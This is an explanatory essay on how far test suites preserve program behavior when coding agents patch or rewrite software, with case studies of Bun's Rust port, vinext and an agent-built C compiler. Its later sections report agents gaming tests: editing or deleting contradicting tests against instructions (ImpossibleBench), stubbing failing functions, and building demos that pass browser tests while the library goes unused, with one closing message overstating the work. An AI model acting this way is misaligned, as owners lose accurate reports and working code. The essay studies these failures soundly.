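So the tests often accept two programs that behave differently. It doesn't follow that the agent's version is the worse one. Goel and colleagues ran the same scripts on the developers' version, which divides the 3,559 units as follows:

| Behavior of the developers' version | Units | Share |
|---|---|---|
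| Same as the agent's patch with the unit | 1,263 | 35.5% |
| Same as the agent's patch without the unit | 1,586 | 44.6% |
| Sometimes one, sometimes the other | 133 | 3.7% |
| Different from both | 169 | 4.7% |
| No difference for the scripts to compare | 408 | 11.5% |

In the first row, the agent made a change that the developers also made but the tests didn't require. Reverting it would do harm. The second row contains changes that nobody seems to have asked for, and these are the most likely to break behavior the agent should have preserved. But many of them could be harmless, like the earlier version of the fee function that charges nothing for an empty basket.

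Developers' patches also contain unneeded code. Goel and colleagues applied the same procedure to the developers' fixes and found that an average of 86.4% of the code units in a patch were needed to pass the tests, compared with 88.7% for the agents on the same tasks. Eleven of the 18 models did significantly better than the developers on this measure, and three, all versions of Gemini Flash, did significantly worse.

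That ranking depends on what counts as needed:

| A unit is needed if reverting it... | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| makes a task test fail | 0.887 | 0.864 |
| makes a task test fail, or removes behavior that the developers' version also has | 0.925 | 0.970 |
| makes a task test fail, or changes any behavior the scripts detect | 0.978 | 0.970 |

Under the study's stricter standard, shown in the second row, the agents fall 4.5 points behind the developers. But this standard favors the developers because it compares the agents' code with the developers' version and the developers' code with itself, so any developer edit that changes behavior automatically counts as needed. The third row treats both alike, and the agents are very slightly ahead again, but under this measure agents also get credit for every unrequested change. None of the three rows shows whether agents or people change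 more than they should.

Across all the developers' fixes, 33% of the code units were not needed to pass the task tests, even though the developers had written or updated some of those tests for the same fix. For 84% of these unneeded units that the scripts covered, reverting the edit changed the program's behavior. Other test files in the project may check some of this behavior, since the experiment used only the tests selected for the benchmark.

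Goel and colleagues also took 2,495 patches with a reliable set of agent-written tests and removed each code unit whenever those tests and the benchmark's pass-to-pass tests still passed without it. This is a mechanical version of telling an agent to tidy the code and keep the tests passing. Afterwards, 89.1% of the patches still passed the full set of task tests, so about one in nine had lost part of the fix. By the stricter standard, more than half of the 863 removed units had been needed. Most of the needed units implemented behavior that neither set of tests exercised, which is a failure of the first premise. The agent had added this behavior only minutes earlier, but a later clean-up of the same project could remove such behavior in the same way once it was part of the existing code.

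### Differences that may not matter

All of these studies use the developers' fix as a reference, but another correct solution may behave differently. In manual checks of Wang and colleagues' sample, however, 22 of the 26 patches that received a clear verdict were wrong. Two of the four correct patches differed from the developers' fix because that fix included a change unrelated to the issue. For the other two, PatchDiff's test used an input that the program was not required to handle.

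That ratio of 22 to 4 probably overstates the problem, because a single bad result can prove a patch wrong, while confirming that a patch is right requires ruling out every possible error. The 51 undecided patches make the overall estimate very uncertain. Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate that about 11% of all accepted patches are wrong, counting those that failed the full suite and none of the undecided ones. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the figure would be 31%.

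Yu and colleagues also reviewed disagreements by hand before declaring a task's tests too weak, but they don't report how many they dismissed as harmless. Goel and colleagues have no human judgments of their unneeded units. They cite a 2026 study in which project maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests, although maintainers can reject a patch for its style as well as its behavior.

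The undecided cases were hard because the issue didn't specify the detail on which the two fixes differed. One concerned Matplotlib, a plotting library, which raised an error when a user tried to save certain figures. An agent's patch let the user save the figure but discarded its canvas, the surface that the figure is drawn on. In the developers' version, the canvas was still available after reloading. Comparing the patch with the old version doesn't help here, because the old version couldn't save these figures at all. When the disputed detail is something the program already did, an owner can at least make that comparison and ask whether anyone depends on the difference. Wang, Pradel and Liu don't say how many of their 51 undecided patches involved existing behavior.

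## Whole programs rewritten by agents against an old test suite

A patch leaves most of a program's code unchanged, and that code mostly behaves as before, whether or not a test checks it. A rewrite replaces all of the old code, so a behavior survives only if the agent reproduces it. The agent might do so because a test fails without it, because it used the old source code as a model, or because a reviewer noticed that the behavior was missing.

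These sources differ in how much they preserve. An agent that rewrote the shop's fee function from its three original tests could set the member fee to any number from 0 up. An agent that translated the old function line by line would almost certainly keep the fee at 2, although no test requires it. In 2026 agents carried out large projects of both kinds, translating the JavaScript runtime Bun from its old source and building a substitute for the web framework Next.js without translating its code.

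### Bun's translation from Zig to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. It also includes a package manager, a test runner and its own versions of many parts of Node.js, the older runtime it is designed to replace. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. Jarred Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which has owned it since December 2025. He used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, so the main account of the port comes from the company that sells the model.

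Zig programmers have to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused a long list of crashes and memory leaks in Bun. Rust's compiler rejects many of those mistakes. Sumner wanted to remove the crashes and leaks while keeping nearly everything else the same, so he had the agents translate the code mechanically and left most of the restructuring for later.

Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner and Claude first wrote a guide that matched Zig patterns to Rust patterns. For each of the 1,448 files, one agent then wrote the translation, two others compared it with the original and looked for faults, and another corrected it. Next, agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors. At first, some of them replaced the functions that had errors with stubs, so Sumner added a rule for the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds. The agents could run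 the tests and start fixing failures only after the program compiled.

Bun's test suite was unusually well suited to checking the rewrite from Zig to Rust because it is written in TypeScript and runs Bun from the outside, as a user's program would. The same tests could therefore check both versions unchanged. If the tests had been in Zig, the agents would have had to rewrite them too, and the same misunderstanding could have ended up in both the program and its tests.

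In the first run on the project's test servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later the number was down to 23. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, 11 days after the work began, when the whole suite passed on every platform:

| Platform | Tests | Assertion calls |
|---|---|---|
| Debian Linux | 60,624 | 1,386,826 |
| macOS | 58,850 | 1,259,953 |
| Windows | 57,337 | 1,007,544 |

The last column counts every time an assertion ran, so one assertion in a loop can add thousands. Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted a test and that he checked by hand that the tests were running. But in *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust*, an outside analysis of the merged code and its history, michaellady (2026) found that agents had adjusted a few tests in the final 48 hours. At least one adjustment had a good reason. The test expected an error on a file with 25,000 levels of nesting,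 but the Rust version needed less memory per level and read the file successfully.

So the fourth premise, that the whole suite ran unaltered, held up well for such a large change. But by 8 July users and developers knew of 19 regressions, all of which the team had fixed.

### How three of the regressions got through

According to Sumner, most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. This probably helps explain why the reviewing agents missed them, since their job was to compare the two versions, and a nearly word-for-word translation gives a reviewer little reason to look closer.

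The clearest case is an assertion inside the program itself, which is a check that stops the program if something the programmer assumed turns out to be false. In simplified form, the two versions are:

```
# Zig: the call runs in every build
assert(insertStale(file) == expected)

# Rust: a release build leaves out the whole line
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected)
```

Zig's `assert` is a function, so the program has to work out its argument, which means calling `insertStale`. Rust's `debug_assert!` disappears from release builds, the ones that users install, and the call disappears with it. That call did necessary work. It added a file to the records that Bun's development server uses to update a web page while the programmer is editing it. Without it, the updates failed in certain React projects. (React is a library for building user interfaces.)

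A test could have caught this by starting the development server on such a project, changing a file and checking that the page updated. It would have needed a release build, because debug builds still made the call. On a debug build, the test would have passed and a coverage tool would have marked the line as run. Searching the new code for `debug_assert!` lines that call functions with side effects might have been quicker than writing tests.

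The second regression concerned text in UTF-16, which stores characters in two-byte units. A UTF-16 file should have an even number of bytes, but a damaged one may have an extra byte at the end. Bun's old helper function divided the number of bytes by two and rounded down, so it ignored the extra byte. The Rust function that replaced it stops the whole program when the length is odd, so calling `Blob.text()` on such a file crashed Bun instead of returning a string as before.

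One more test would have caught this. Its input would be the two-byte mark that identifies UTF-16, followed by three bytes, and it would assert that the call returns a string. Tests on well-formed files could have run every line of the function without showing the difference. The old code had no explicit rule for tolerating an odd byte either, and did so only because it rounded down. The team restored the tolerance by dropping the odd byte before the conversion.

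The third regression was a number that nobody had filled in. Bun keeps long file names in a list, which continues in overflow blocks once its main part is full. In the Zig version each block held 2,048 names. The translated code set the size to 64, with a comment describing it as a stand-in until a later phase of the port. The limits that Sumner gives fit a main part with room for 8,192 names and up to 4,095 overflow blocks:

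| Version | Calculation | Maximum number of names |
|---|---|---|
| Zig | 8,192 + 4,095 × 2,048 | 8,394,752 |
| Rust port | 8,192 + 4,095 × 64 | 270,272 |

Real projects reached the lower limit and then hit an old mistake in the code for the last block. The agents had translated this mistake faithfully, and few projects, if any, could have reached it before. In the Rust version, a check stopped the program with an error. The Zig builds for macOS and Linux left out that check, so they would have written past the end of the list.

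To catch the wrong block size, a test would have to register more than 270,272 long file names and then look them up. Few projects have a test like that, although Bun's suite includes stress tests, such as one that starts about 10,000 processes. A test that the block size is exactly 2,048 would be easy to write, but it would specify too much, because a programmer may have good reasons to choose another size. Here too it would have been easier to search the code, this time for leftover stand-ins. The port had a standard marker for unfinished work, and michaellady found none of those markers in the merged code. But the stand-in for the block size was an ordinary constant with a comment, so searching for the markers could not find it.

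A fourth, less harmful regression made Bun print the name `oxfmt` as `oxfmtr` when it listed packages to update. The Rust version looked for formatting codes in the finished text as well as in the template. An assertion on the exact output of that command would have caught the error.

### Faults that the agents found without the tests

The agents also read the code and inspected the compiled program to look for false guarantees about shared objects. In Rust, a function can receive an object with a guarantee that no other code will change it while the function runs. The compiler relies on this to save work, for example by reading a value once and reusing it. The translated code gave this guarantee in places where it was false. Some of Bun's functions call a user's JavaScript while they run, and that JavaScript can change the same object, leaving the function with an outdated value.

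According to michaellady, the agents listed 277 suspicious places, of which 73 survived review. They then examined the machine code and confirmed that the compiler had produced wrong behavior in 23 of the 73. The team corrected 22 of these and changed the program that generates much of this code so that it no longer gives the guarantee by default. michaellady found the remaining one in the merged code. Nobody seems to have detected these faults through a failing test, and michaellady infers that the suite alone could not be relied on to catch them. The faults occur only when a user's JavaScript changes an object at exactly the wrong moment, and a test does this only if its author thought of it.

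michaellady also points out that the tests were the only judge of whether behavior had stayed the same. Nobody recorded what the Zig version did and compared it with the Rust version, so a difference that no assertion checked could not show up. The project did review the code for security afterwards, and Sumner reports 11 rounds of this. It also began to fuzz Bun's parsers, that is, to run them on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. After 100 billion runs, this had led to about 15 proposed fixes. These fixes can't simply be added to the 19 regressions, because a flaw that agents copied correctly from the Zig code is not a regression.

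### Why 19 regressions don't give a rate

A count of 19 regressions in half a million lines of code can't establish that the port preserved almost everything, though it may have.

A regression rate needs a total to divide by, and nobody can count the behaviors of a program like Bun. The wrong block size, for example, could count as one lost behavior or as one for each project with more than 270,272 long file names. Dividing by the number of tests makes no sense, because the regressions are by definition ones the tests did not detect. Dividing by lines gives one known regression per 28,184 lines of Zig, which might help somebody plan repairs after another port, but it doesn't measure preserved behavior, because a line may affect every user or none.

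The 19 also includes only what people had noticed by 8 July. Bun had not yet made a general release of the Rust version, though some large users had adopted it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had run on it since 17 June, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed". This is good evidence that the port preserved the behavior Claude Code depends on. But a single application uses the same parts of Bun however many people run it, and it may never open a damaged UTF-16 file.

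Later releases don't allow a clean update of the count, because each one makes it harder to tell which faults the rewrite introduced. The first general release in Rust came on 20 August, and Sumner and colleagues (2026), in *Bun 1.4*, report that the project now runs 1,517 more tests from Node.js's own suite on every change. Two weeks later, Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.1*, announced fixes for 202 issues, but that total can't be taken as a count of port regressions. Bun 1.4.2 followed a day later and fixed two more regressions. One came from 1.4.1, not from the port. The other affected a feature for keeping data attached to a request, which 1.4.1 had just made faster, so that change is a more likely cause than the port.

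There is also no human port to compare with, so the 19 can't show whether agents preserved behavior better or worse than people would have. Sumner estimates that the same port would have taken three engineers a year, and they would presumably have made mistakes too.

### vinext and the tests that nobody ported

In February 2026 an engineering manager at Cloudflare used an AI model to build a substitute for Next.js in about a week, for roughly $1,100. Next.js is a framework for building websites with React, developed by Vercel, which competes with Cloudflare in selling hosting for it. The substitute, vinext, is meant to run an existing Next.js site unchanged. Faulkner's *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* describes it as a reimplementation on top of a different build tool, so, unlike in Bun's port, the agent had no old file to translate line by line. It relied on the model's knowledge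 of Next.js, the documentation and tests.

Faulkner would define a task and have the AI write the code and its tests. If the test suite passed, he merged the result, and if it failed, the AI got the errors and tried again. The project had over 1,700 unit tests and 380 tests that operate a web browser. Some came directly from the Next.js suite, but the AI wrote others for its own code. Cloudflare warned on the *vinext* project page that people had not reviewed most of the code line by line, and Faulkner called the software experimental.

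His post also gives a coverage figure of 94%, which is the share of Next.js features that vinext supported, not code coverage. feedthejim, a critic from the Next.js side, objected that the figure came from a checklist of 52 items and included partially supported features, whereas Next.js has 13,708 test cases. For one feature, which shows several pages side by side, he counted 15 tests in vinext and 90 in Next.js. He has an interest in making a competitor look bad, but his objection is sound, because a checklist of features can't show how many of the old tests' requirements the new program meets.

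A serious fault soon appeared in a feature that the checklist would count as supported. A Next.js site can have a file called `proxy.ts` with a function that runs before each request, and many sites use it to send visitors who haven't logged in to a login page. Next.js used to call this kind of code middleware. The function can be the file's default export or have the name `proxy`. vinext's production code looked for it like this:

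```
handler = module.default or module.middleware
```

In production, vinext never looked for `module.proxy`, so it ignored a site's login check with that name and let everyone in. The same check worked correctly during development. Sanglé-Ferrière (2026) reports in *How we found and fixed a critical auth bypass* that AI agents from his company, Cubic, which sells this kind of code scanning, found the fault and submitted a repair.

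In the vinext repository issue *Systematic audit of Next.js test suite (file-by-file)*, southpolesteve explains that the developers had listed the features they implemented and then looked for matching Next.js tests. Since other tests already covered middleware, nobody opened the directory `proxy-missing-export`. The test in it requires Next.js to raise an error when a proxy file lacks the expected function, but vinext let requests through unprotected.

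That test covers a related but slightly different case from the fault Cubic found. It uses a file with no valid function, whereas the sites at risk had a valid one that vinext overlooked, so porting the test might not have revealed the missing name. But if the developers had then made the production code raise an error when it found no function, a site with a named `proxy` function would have failed visibly instead of running without its login check. A direct test would build a site for production with a function called `proxy` and assert that it redirects a visitor who hasn't logged in.

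Sanglé-Ferrière adds that the model could not have known about named `proxy` functions, because they are newer than most models' training data. But that is hard to reconcile with his report that they worked in development. A better explanation is that vinext implements the same behavior in several places. *Confession Density Isn't Bug Density*, by MarisollieNULL, quotes vinext's instructions for agents, which list four server implementations that must be kept in sync. Testing one of these implementations does not check the other three.

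### Behavior that no upstream test covered

Porting every Next.js test would still have left gaps. In *Vibe-Hacking Cloudflare’s vinext*, Pedhapati and Jaiswal scanned the code with AI agents from their company, Hacktron, which sells security testing. The scan produced 45 findings. They validated 24 by hand and list four of those as critical, but warn that the model often misjudges severity. They also report that Vercel's security team had independently found some of the same faults and that Cloudflare fixed the ones they reported. Vercel and Hacktron both benefit from such findings, but other people can check several of the faults because Pedhapati and Jaiswal published the requests that trigger them.

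One fault let visitors past a login check by encoding the address twice. In web addresses, `%61` stands for the letter a and `%25` for a percent sign:

| Stage | Address |
|---|---|
| The request arrives | `/%2561dmin` |
| vinext decodes it once and runs the site's login check | `/%61dmin` |
| vinext decodes it again and chooses the page | `/admin` |

The login check applies to addresses that begin with `/admin`, so it skips this one, and vinext then serves the protected page. Next.js decodes the address once and passes the result to every later stage, so its login check and page selection can't use different versions of the address. Next.js developers therefore have little reason to test for such a mismatch. The old structure prevented it, and that protection was lost when the agent chose a different structure.

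Another fault was that vinext reused stored responses without comparing the login details sent with each request. To save time, it kept responses to data requests and returned them for later requests with the same address, method and content. If Alice asked for her profile and Bob then asked for his at the same address, Bob got Alice's. According to Pedhapati and Jaiswal, Next.js avoids this with a rule found in neither its documentation nor its tests. Its developers added the rule after problems in real use, so only somebody who read the source code closely would have carried it over.

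On Cloudflare's servers, vinext could also mix up two simultaneous requests because both stored their data in the same place. One user's page could then contain another user's session. vinext's tests passed because they sent one request at a time. Sending two requests at once with different login details would have exposed the fault at least some of the time.

These cases differ in what had kept the behavior in place in Next.js, and therefore in what the rewrite would have needed:

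| Behavior | What specified it in Next.js | What vinext did |
|---|---|---|
| A proxy file without the right function causes an error | a test that nobody had ported | let requests through |
| Middleware runs on addresses under `/api` by default | the documentation, by Hacktron's account | skipped those addresses |
| The login check and the page selection use the same address | the structure of the code | decoded the address twice |
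| Users with different login details don't share stored answers | an unwritten rule in the code | gave the first user's answer to everyone |

Only the first row shows a failure to use the existing suite. In response, vinext developer southpolesteve proposed going through every test directory in Next.js, more than 365 for the newer of its two routing systems alone, and recording whether vinext needed the tests in each. vinext's instructions now also require agents to search the Next.js tests before working on a feature or fixing a bug.

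This seems to have helped. In May 2026 MarisollieNULL, an outside auditor who had expected to find faults, sent about 30 requests to four test sites and found no faults worth reporting. By then vinext's suite also checked that an invalid proxy file causes an error. Thirty requests are a small sample, and MarisollieNULL doesn't claim to have searched exhaustively. The cases in the other rows would need a different remedy, because even a complete copy of the old suite would not test rules that nobody wrote down.

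### Checks that don't depend on the old assertions

One way to check behavior that a fixed suite doesn't cover is to generate new inputs, as with Claude's C compiler. Its agents also worked against tests that existed before they started, although the compiler isn't a translation of an older program. According to Sanglé-Ferrière, 16 Claude agents wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust, and the compiler passed 99% of the GCC torture tests, a collection of programs that GCC's developers use to check their own C compiler.

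John Regehr (2026), whose research group develops tools for testing compilers, then tested the compiler on random programs. The tool YARPGen generates a program and computes what it should print. If the compiled program prints something else, the compiler has compiled it incorrectly. Regehr found 11 such bugs. In one, the compiler treated large unsigned numbers as if they fit in the smaller range of signed numbers, so it used the wrong method to divide them. He describes most of the bugs as mistakes someone would make by implementing C without reading its standard carefully.

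Regehr had another coding agent, Codex, repair each bug and add a test for it. After that, about 200,000 new programs from YARPGen and about 200,000 from a second tool, Csmith, revealed no further errors. He had thought the compiler might be so specialized to its original tests that it could never handle C in general. Eleven repairs ruled that out for the kinds of program these tools generate, though he expects more bugs in other kinds of program.

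Random testing also provides the total needed to estimate a failure rate, which is missing for Bun. An earlier trial of the unrepaired compiler produced errors on 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. If the repaired compiler still failed on more than 1 in 65,000 programs, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failure in 200,000. This estimate applies only to programs generated the way YARPGen generates them.

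The developers of Ladybird, a web browser, also used the old code as an oracle. When agents helped them port part of its JavaScript engine, LibJS, to Rust, they ran test262, the standard conformance suite for JavaScript, and required the new code's output to match the old code's byte for byte. This way, nobody has to decide in advance which parts of the output matter. In the shop example, the comparison would have caught a wrong member fee on the input of test 3.

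michaellady recommends a check of this kind for future ports, but it only replaces the assertions and not the inputs. Comparing Bun's two versions would have exposed the UTF-16 crash only if somebody had supplied a file with an odd byte, and the block size only with more than 270,272 file names. It also requires an old version that runs and whose output people are content to keep exactly, including its mistakes.

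| Project | Suite | Result on the suite | What escaped | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun's port to Rust | Bun's own TypeScript suite, 60,624 tests on Debian | all passed | 19 known regressions by 8 July 2026 | after the merge, at least one of them when real projects hit it |
| vinext | over 1,700 unit tests and 380 browser tests, some ported from Next.js | a pass was the condition for merging | a bypass of login checks, and 24 findings that Hacktron validated by hand | scans by Cubic's and Hacktron's AI agents |
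| Claude's C compiler | GCC torture tests | 99% passed, according to Sanglé-Ferrière | 11 bugs that produced wrong programs | random programs from YARPGen |

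## Agents that choose, edit or work toward the tests

Bun's agents worked under a developer who checked that the whole suite ran and that nobody had skipped or deleted a test. On a routine task, the agent itself may decide which tests to run. It can also edit a test file as easily as any other file, and it uses the test results to decide what to change next. An owner who sees only the final passing result may not know which tests ran, whether the agent changed them, or how many attempts it took to pass them.

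### Choosing which tests to run

Running a large suite after every edit takes a long time, so an agent may run only the tests that seem relevant, such as those in the test file named after the file it changed. It can then miss indirect effects. If the shop's confirmation email calls the checkout, which calls the fee function, a wrong fee might make only the email test fail, and an agent that runs just the fee tests would miss the failure.

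Regression test selection is the practice of working out which tests a change could affect. Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, adapted it for coding agents. Their tool reads a Python project without running it and builds a graph of its files, functions, classes and tests. The connections record, for example, that one function calls another or that a test exercises a function. When the agent changes a file, the tool scores the tests connected to it:

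score = 0.7 × weight of the connection + 0.3 × confidence in the link

| How the test is connected to the change | Weight | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It tests the changed code directly | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| It depends on the changed file as a whole | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| It reaches the changed code through one to three calls | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| It imports the changed file | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

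The shop's fee tests would score 0.97 and the email test 0.66. The tool selects up to 50 tests by default, starting with the highest scores. The agent receives a text file that lists the tests for each source file, with short instructions to look up the relevant tests, run them and fix any failures.

Alonso and colleagues tried this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with a small open model that runs on consumer hardware. They counted how many pass-to-pass tests failed after the agent's patch:

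| Setup | Patches | Pass-to-pass tests | Failures | Patches with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 86 | 9,245 | 562 (6.1%) | 26 |
| Instructions to write tests first | 75 | 8,040 | 799 (9.9%) | 25 |
| Test-first work with the list of tests at risk | 74 | 8,536 | 155 (1.8%) | 25 |

The list reduced failures by 72%, but about as many patches as before broke something. Two tasks in astropy, an astronomy library, account for 390 of the 407 failures avoided. In one, the plain agent's patch failed all 322 pass-to-pass tests, and the patch made with the list failed 12. In the other, the plain agent's patch failed all 80, and the agent with the list produced no patch. A patch that fails every test has probably stopped the program from loading, and running almost any of the tests would reveal that. The result is better evidence for running some relevant tests than for choosing them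 with this graph.

The increase under the test-first instructions also comes mostly from four patches that failed every test, which account for 683 of the 799 failures. Alonso and colleagues suggest that the long instructions left the small model less room for the project's code, and that the agent attempted more ambitious fixes without knowing which tests those fixes put at risk. They ran no significance tests and warn that stronger models may react differently. In a second trial, with another small model and 25 tasks, no patch broke a pass-to-pass test with or without the list, so the trial couldn't confirm either effect.

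A graph built from source code also misses connections that exist only while the program runs, for example when the program picks a function by a name in its settings file. Selected tests can give an agent quick feedback while it works, but somebody still has to run the whole suite at the end. When Wang, Pradel and Liu ran the whole suite on patches that SWE-bench had accepted, 7.8% of them failed.

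### Edits that make a failing test pass

Suppose the agent adding express delivery accidentally raises the non-member fee from 5 to 6, and test 2 fails. The right response is to restore the fee, but the agent could also edit the test:

| Edit to test 2 | What the test then checks |
|---|---|
| Assert that `fee(20, no)` is 6 | that the fee is the new, wrong one |
| Assert that `fee(20, no)` is at least 0 | that the fee is not negative |
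| Delete the test | nothing |

All three edits make the suite pass while the shop overcharges its customers. But if the owner had asked for a fee of 6, changing the expected value to 6 would be a legitimate update, and leaving the test alone would be a mistake. A reviewer has to compare the edited test with the request to tell whether the edit is legitimate.

Loosening an assertion is usually harder to justify than changing its expected value, because a new requirement normally replaces one exact result with another. There are exceptions, such as the oracle that passed only if the result was exactly 1⅓. Deleting a test is legitimate when the owner asked the agent to remove the feature that the test checks.

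In some projects, tests compare the program's output with stored copies of the expected output, known as golden files, and a command can regenerate many of these files at once from whatever the program now prints. The tests then pass whether the new output is right or wrong. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' changes to make programs faster, most of the test files that OpenAI's Codex touched were regenerated golden files in a single project.

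A performance fix should not change a program's results, so few existing tests should need changing. In the same study, 472 of 1,259 performance fixes changed test files. Of these, 56% only added test cases, 25% only modified existing ones, 19% did both, and three fixes removed tests. The study doesn't establish how many of the modifications weakened a test.

### Rerunning the old suite

An owner doesn't have to judge every edited test if the old ones are still available:

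1. Before the agent starts, save the tests with their helper files and settings, and confirm that they pass.
2. When the agent has finished, put the saved files back around its version of the program, including any that it deleted.
3. Run that old suite in full, and run the agent's version of the suite separately.
4. For each old test that fails, check whether the task required the change.

The old test 2 fails on the version with a fee of 6, no matter how the agent edited its own copy of the test. Some failures will be harmless, such as when a test calls a function by a name the agent was asked to change. The owner then has a list of specific disagreements between the old tests and the new code to settle, instead of a single passing result.

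Benchmarks differ in whether they restore test files before scoring. SWE-bench Verified's grading script restores the test files it uses, so agents can't improve their score by editing those files. Goel and colleagues report that another benchmark, DeepSWE, doesn't restore them. They reverted agents' test edits on DeepSWE one at a time and found that in 449 of 2,889 cases (15.5%), a test needed the edit to pass. Many of these edits could be legitimate updates, but they show that editing tests can affect a verdict when the original files aren't restored.

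The agent's new tests are no substitute for the old ones. As Raghavendra and colleagues found, agents rarely test what should stay unchanged.

### How often agents weaken tests

*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 23% of agents' commits added or modified test files, compared with 13% of other commits. The figure combines new tests with changes to old ones, so it shows only that agents often work in test files.

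Milanese and colleagues compared merged Java pull requests by agents and by people. Within the same repository and for changes of the same size, agents added tests more often than people did. They modified existing tests in about 5 to 8 fewer of every 100 pull requests and deleted tests in 1 to 4 fewer. The difference in deletions was smallest for tests of the code that the pull request changed. Agents deleted such a test in 3.7% of pull requests and people in 4.6%.

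When agents did modify a test, they were about as likely as people to remove or rewrite an assertion:

| Change to a modified test | Agent involved | No agent detected |
|---|---|---|
| Removed or rewrote at least one assertion | 14.0% | 13.9% |
| Added or rewrote at least one assertion | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| Lost every assertion | 0.79% | 0.49% |

The last row is the study's closest measure of weakened tests. Those losses were concentrated in a few projects, and some may be harmless cases in which a developer moved the checks into a helper method. A rewritten assertion may also be stronger than the old one. Milanese and colleagues conclude that they can't tell from their data whether agents weaken tests more often than developers do. The sample also excludes unmerged pull requests, so it misses any weakened test that led a reviewer to reject the change.

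A controlled experiment can remove doubt about whether an edit was legitimate. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered benchmark tests to contradict the written specification. In the shop example, the specification would set a fee of 5 while a test expected 6. The researchers told the models to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by disobeying.

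On the SWE-bench version, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in which one expected value was wrong and 54% of those in which two assertions contradicted each other. For the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, modifying tests was the main method in more than 79% of the passes on the contradictory tasks. These rates don't estimate how often agents weaken tests in ordinary work, because the models date from 2025 and a task that can't be passed honestly puts far more pressure on an agent than most real tasks do. They do show that an instruction not to edit tests is weak protection.

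On shorter problems, the wording of the prompt greatly affected how often models passed the contradictory tasks. When prompted to follow the specification "and pass all tests", GPT-5 and o3 each passed more than 85% of them. When prompted to stop and explain any faulty test, GPT-5 passed 1% and o3 passed 33%. An owner's instruction that says only "keep the tests green" is much closer to the first prompt.

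### A library that the tests never touched

An agent can also work toward passing the tests instead of completing the task, even if it leaves every test unchanged. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz studied this at Microsoft in *Building to the Test* (2026). They gave agents a working data table written in React and asked for an equivalent in Angular, another framework for building web interfaces. The result had to be a library that other programs could call.

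The researchers wrote 222 tests that operate the table in a web browser, and the original React version passes all of them. Browser tests need a page to act on, so these ran against a demo application that was supposed to use the library. The agents could run the tests but not read them, and saw only each test's name and whether it passed.

Both agents used GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and the other with GPT-5.5. Each did the task three times without the tests, three times with the tests alone, and three times with the tests and a warning to treat them as a development aid, not as the goal. The researchers then inspected the parts of each library that handled row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. They checked whether the demo called the library for each of these or contained its own copy.

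| Agent | Tests available | Scores out of 222 | Runs with library parts unused or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | no | 165, 177, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude | yes, with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude | yes, without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT | no | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT | yes, with the warning | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT | yes, without the warning | 221, 221, 222 | 3 of 3 |

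Without the tests, both agents delivered real libraries with some behavior missing. When they had the tests, 11 of 12 runs scored 221 or 222. The other, a GPT run that never used the suite, scored 161, about the same as the runs without tests. In all five GPT runs that used the suite, at least three of the four library parts were unused or missing. One of those runs produced only a demo in a single 1,758-line file, though its closing message described a finished set of table components.

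To confirm the inspection, Ma and colleagues disabled the 12 existing library parts that the demo didn't use, one at a time, and reran the tests after each change. No score changed. When they disabled the resizing code in a Claude run whose demo did use the library, 12 of the 29 resizing tests failed. A developer who installed one of the unused libraries would rely on code that none of the 222 tests had run.

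Even the Claude runs with a working library did less of the work that the tests didn't measure. All three runs without the suite wrote 10 or 11 test files and included the file needed to publish the library. None of the six runs with the suite did either.

The experiment was small, with 18 runs, two agents and one component, and Ma and colleagues present it as evidence that the problem exists, not of how common it is. They also had to write the code connecting a demo to the six libraries from the runs without tests, which may have affected those scores. The difference between the agents could come from the models or from how Copilot sets each of them up. The agents were also building something new, with a structural requirement that browser tests were poorly suited to check. An owner who asks for a change to an existing program may have similar requirements, for example that other programs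 can keep calling the same functions.

### The arithmetic of revising until the tests pass

As the earlier example of 100 changes showed, revising until the tests pass raises the share of passing changes that are broken. How far it rises depends on what happens to the rejected drafts. Suppose, again with illustrative inputs and not measurements, that agents write 1,000 first drafts, 10% of them break something, and the suite catches 60% of the broken ones. It rejects 60 drafts and misses 40:

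| What happens to the rejected drafts | Changes that pass | Broken | Share broken | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner discards them | 940 | 40 | 4.3% | 900 |
| Agents revise them, and half the revisions satisfy only the tests | 1,000 | 70 | 7.0% | 930 |
| Agents revise them, and every revision repairs the fault | 1,000 | 40 | 4.0% | 960 |

In general, if *b* is the share of drafts that are broken, *c* the share of those that the suite catches, and *f* the share of revisions that satisfy only the tests, the final share of broken changes is:

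*b* × (1 − *c* × (1 − *f*))

With these inputs, 0.10 × (1 − 0.60 × 0.50) = 0.07, or 7%. If *f* is 1, the result is 10%, the same as with no suite, even though every change passes every test.

The main reply to this argument is that revising rejected drafts usually improves the program, even though it makes a passing result less informative. Agents also use test feedback to repair real faults. The last column shows that even when half of the revisions are bad, the owner ends up with 30 more sound changes than by discarding the rejected drafts. The share of broken changes is also lower than the 10% that the agents would have delivered without any tests.

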